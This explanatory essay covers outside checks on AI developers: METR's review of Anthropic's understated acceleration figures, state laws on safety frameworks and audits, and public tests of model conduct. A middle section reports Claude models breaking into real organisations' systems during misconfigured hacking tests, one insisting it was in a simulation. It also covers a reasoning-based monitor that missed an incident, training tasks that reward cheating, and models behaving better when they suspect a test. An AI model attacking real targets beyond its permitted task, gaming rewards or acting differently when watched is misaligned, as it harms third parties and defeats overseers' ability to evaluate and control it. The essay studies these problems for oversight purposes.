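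Developers also publish policies that describe how they will manage risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, but says that most risk management initiatives are still voluntary. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that because Anthropic can change the contents of its policy at any time, "the central principle is trust".

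### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside assessor with internal access can compare what a developer publishes with what its staff know. In 2026 Anthropic gave such access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw training data, internal surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff.

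METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from using AI to do the research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix safety problems before the next model arrives.

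The second document reviews what Anthropic told the public about this in August. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that the company might plausibly have passed a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

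The public statement was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it misled readers. "Not yet" suggests that the company was sure it had not reached the mark, when in fact it was unsure. The law firm would be doing something similar if it told clients its error rate was "below 2 per cent" when its best estimate was 1.97 per cent and its managers thought the real figure might be higher.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

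Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. METR could say where a conclusion depended on redacted material but not what the material was. Readers can mainly examine a set of benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement also drew on the redacted evidence, and its staff did not all agree.

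Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This reason is plausible, but a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same one, and readers cannot tell which is happening.

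The episode gives some reason to trust Anthropic. A company that cared only about its image would probably not have given an assessor a private report that was less confident than the public one, or let the assessor publish the comparison while it was preparing to sell shares. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Against that, the public had to wait three months and rely on an outside group to learn how unsure the company was. A reader who accepted the August report as written would have been too confident, and should probably be more suspicious of any figure in the company's next report that falls just short of a threshold.

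This assessment covered only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic is less candid than its competitors. Outsiders know about this understatement only because Anthropic let somebody look for it. If people punish the companies that allow inspections and ignore the ones that don't, fewer companies will allow inspections.

METR is also a guardian of the kind Shapiro worried about, so people have to trust it too. It takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which they could withdraw. Even so, in May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

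A favourable review is stronger evidence if the developer had no power to stop its publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers saw only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a developer vetoed every unfavourable review, all the published ones would be favourable, and readers would never know about the rest.

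Outsiders would depend less on METR if a second body could see the unredacted report, which ran to about 100 pages. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests that the US Congress should demand it. A government body could check whether the redactions protect research secrets without making those secrets public.

### What the law requires

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. Schneier wanted governments to impose legal duties on companies instead, and three American states have begun to do so for developers of the most advanced models.

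California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the only one of the three to require independent annual audits, which begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

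California's bill originally included audits too. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, written in September 2025 shortly before the bill became law, reports that legislators had just removed them. It argues that without audits, catching a company that broke its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on an employee speaking up. Whistleblower protections are therefore very important, but employees can report only what they notice. Publishing a framework still has some value even if nobody checks it. The article suggests that judges could later use published policies to define reasonable care, so a company that ignored its own might find it harder to defend itself in court.

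The value of the Illinois audits will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a framework and that managers have signed the right forms would learn about as much as the one who counted ticks on the law firm's letters. An auditor with access to internal data, as METR had, would have noticed that the private and public versions of the August report differed. A legal duty would also remove one weakness of METR's position, since the developer could not decline an audit in a given year.

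### When the surrounding arrangement fails

If outsiders had all the evidence they wanted and it showed that a developer was careful and honest, they might think the model's own conduct hardly matters, because the organisation would contain any harm. Some security experts recommend designing systems on this principle. "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls," Diana Kelley of Noma Security says in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*. A model that can't reach anything valuable can't do much damage, just as a model's error rate doesn't matter if a check catches every error.

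Kelley was commenting on an accident in which the controls failed. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its ability to carry out cyberattacks by asking it to break into a fictional target in a closed environment. These tests run without the safeguards that released models have. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations during such tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet, although the models were told they had no internet access.

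Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's main defence was the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several defences. Once that configuration failed, the outcome depended on the model, and the models behaved differently.

Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task before it attacked anyone, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. An internal research model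 also broke into several systems but stopped when it worked out that they were real.

In the last case, the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, so it is weak evidence that a well-behaved model can make up for a bad arrangement. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the incident, it continued the attack more often than not. Anthropic also built a simulated version of a misconfigured test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

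Suppose a company mistakenly leaves one test in 1,000 open to the internet, and models behave in those tests as they did in the simulation. Mythos 5 would then do serious harm in eight tests out of 10,000, and the newer models in three. If the company also made a tenth as many configuration mistakes, the newer models would do serious harm in three tests out of 100,000. The reductions in harm from better conduct and better controls multiply, so a company has reason to improve both unless one is already perfect.

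This calculation assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, but they may not be. In two of the four incidents, the intended target had stopped working, so the model had no permitted way to finish its task. A badly run test can therefore both give a model the opportunity to do harm and make the model more likely to do it. The monitors may not be independent of the model either. Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Several kinds would have caught all or most of the incidents, but one kind, which relies on the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

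A developer's organisation also shapes its model's conduct. Models can learn bad habits from training tasks that reward cheating, so someone has to find and remove those tasks. Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026 and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in use longer. A deployer such as the law firm receives the model after these decisions and cannot undo them, though it can add checks around the model.

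Anthropic's account of the incidents also changed. Hamit (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that in July the company described them as closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. The company deserves credit for publishing the correction, but an outsider who read only the July report would have misunderstood the cause, or at least missed half of it.

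Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. Anthropic's first search, covering about 141,000 test records, found three. Staff found the fourth, from January 2026, in August while gathering records to share with METR, so METR's planned investigation was useful before it started. A 72-hour legal deadline would have made little difference to an incident that nobody noticed for seven months. At least two of the affected organisations had not detected the intrusions themselves, according to Hamit, so outsiders might never have heard of them without Anthropic's own search.

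### Public tests of conduct

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test how it behaves without the developer's help. For example, they can give several models the same tasks and count how often each cheats. Because the tasks are the same, any difference probably comes mostly from the models. Even models from one company can differ widely, as Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did in Anthropic's simulation. The law firm could not have predicted that gap from Anthropic's reputation or safety policy.

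The firm's own checks would not remove such a difference either. Suppose one model cheats on 1 per cent of tasks in a public test and another on 60 per cent. If each model cheated at its test rate on 1,000 of the firm's tasks, a reviewer who missed 20 per cent of the cheating would miss about two cases from the first model and about 120 from the second. The real numbers would depend on how often the firm's tasks offered a chance to cheat, and ordinary legal work probably offers fewer chances than a test of cheating does. But if the firm has to choose between the two models for work that is hard to check, this is a strong reason to prefer the first.

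A low rate of cheating is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a model cheats on 1 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and on 20 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 95 per cent of test runs, its measured rate of cheating is about 2 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real tasks, it cheats on about 18 per cent of them, about nine times the measured rate. Suspecting a test does not necessarily make a model behave better, but an outsider who sees only the measured rate cannot rule out a gap like this.

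Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might have been more careful with a real target, so Anthropic hesitates to draw conclusions about real use from these results. But Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation during the real incident, so a model's belief that nothing is at stake can be harmful.

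Evidence from real use avoids much of this problem. The 100 letters that the law firm's lawyer rechecks each month are work the model did for actual clients, with nothing in the instructions to mark it as a test. But the firm gets this evidence only after it has started using the model, when some of the mistakes will already have reached clients. The evidence also covers only the firm's own kind of work. Public tests are still the better way to rule out a model that behaves badly even when it may suspect that somebody is watching.

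Tests of released models also cannot reveal what a developer has not released. In the documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's benchmark estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet launched. An outsider without internal access would have measured the company as it was some months earlier.

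### Whether trust in AI follows trust in institutions

Most people will never read a risk report or look up a cheating rate, so they may judge AI partly by how much they trust the institutions around it. Two papers from 2026 examine whether they do.

Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples of the World Values Survey. The question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which is not quite the same as whether people trust it. Optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer, and was among the leading predictors in every country sample. Confidence in institutions was linked to people's views of AI only in some groups.

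They also sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The share with a favourable view ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 per cent across the groups, so people with similar values often disagreed about AI. The role of institutional trust may be uneven because such trust can work in two ways. Some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to control it, while others may welcome it because they consider existing institutions corrupt or biased and hope that machines will do better. If both happen, the two effects would partly cancel out in an average. The survey can't show whether they do, because it had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace any particular institution.

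The link was clearer in a smaller survey that compared two products. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 users in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Respondents rated China's DeepSeek and America's ChatGPT on competence and reliability, and on how far they felt an emotional bond with each. People with more trust in institutions felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek relative to ChatGPT, and also judged its competence more favourably. DeepSeek's advantage was weaker among people with less trust in institutions.

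The sample was mostly young people and students, and the survey cannot show that trust in institutions caused trust in DeepSeek. National pride, for example, could increase both. China also restricts access to ChatGPT, so users comparing the two products may think about governments more than the café owner would when she reads a letter about notice periods.

Even if trust does pass from institutions to models, it may not be well placed. A user's trust in the Chinese government does not change how many mistakes DeepSeek makes. If she relies on the government's approval, she has good reason for confidence only if officials have tested the model on the kind of task she gives it. Similarly, California's SB 53 does not require an independent audit, which matters to a Californian who trusts Claude because the state regulates its developer.
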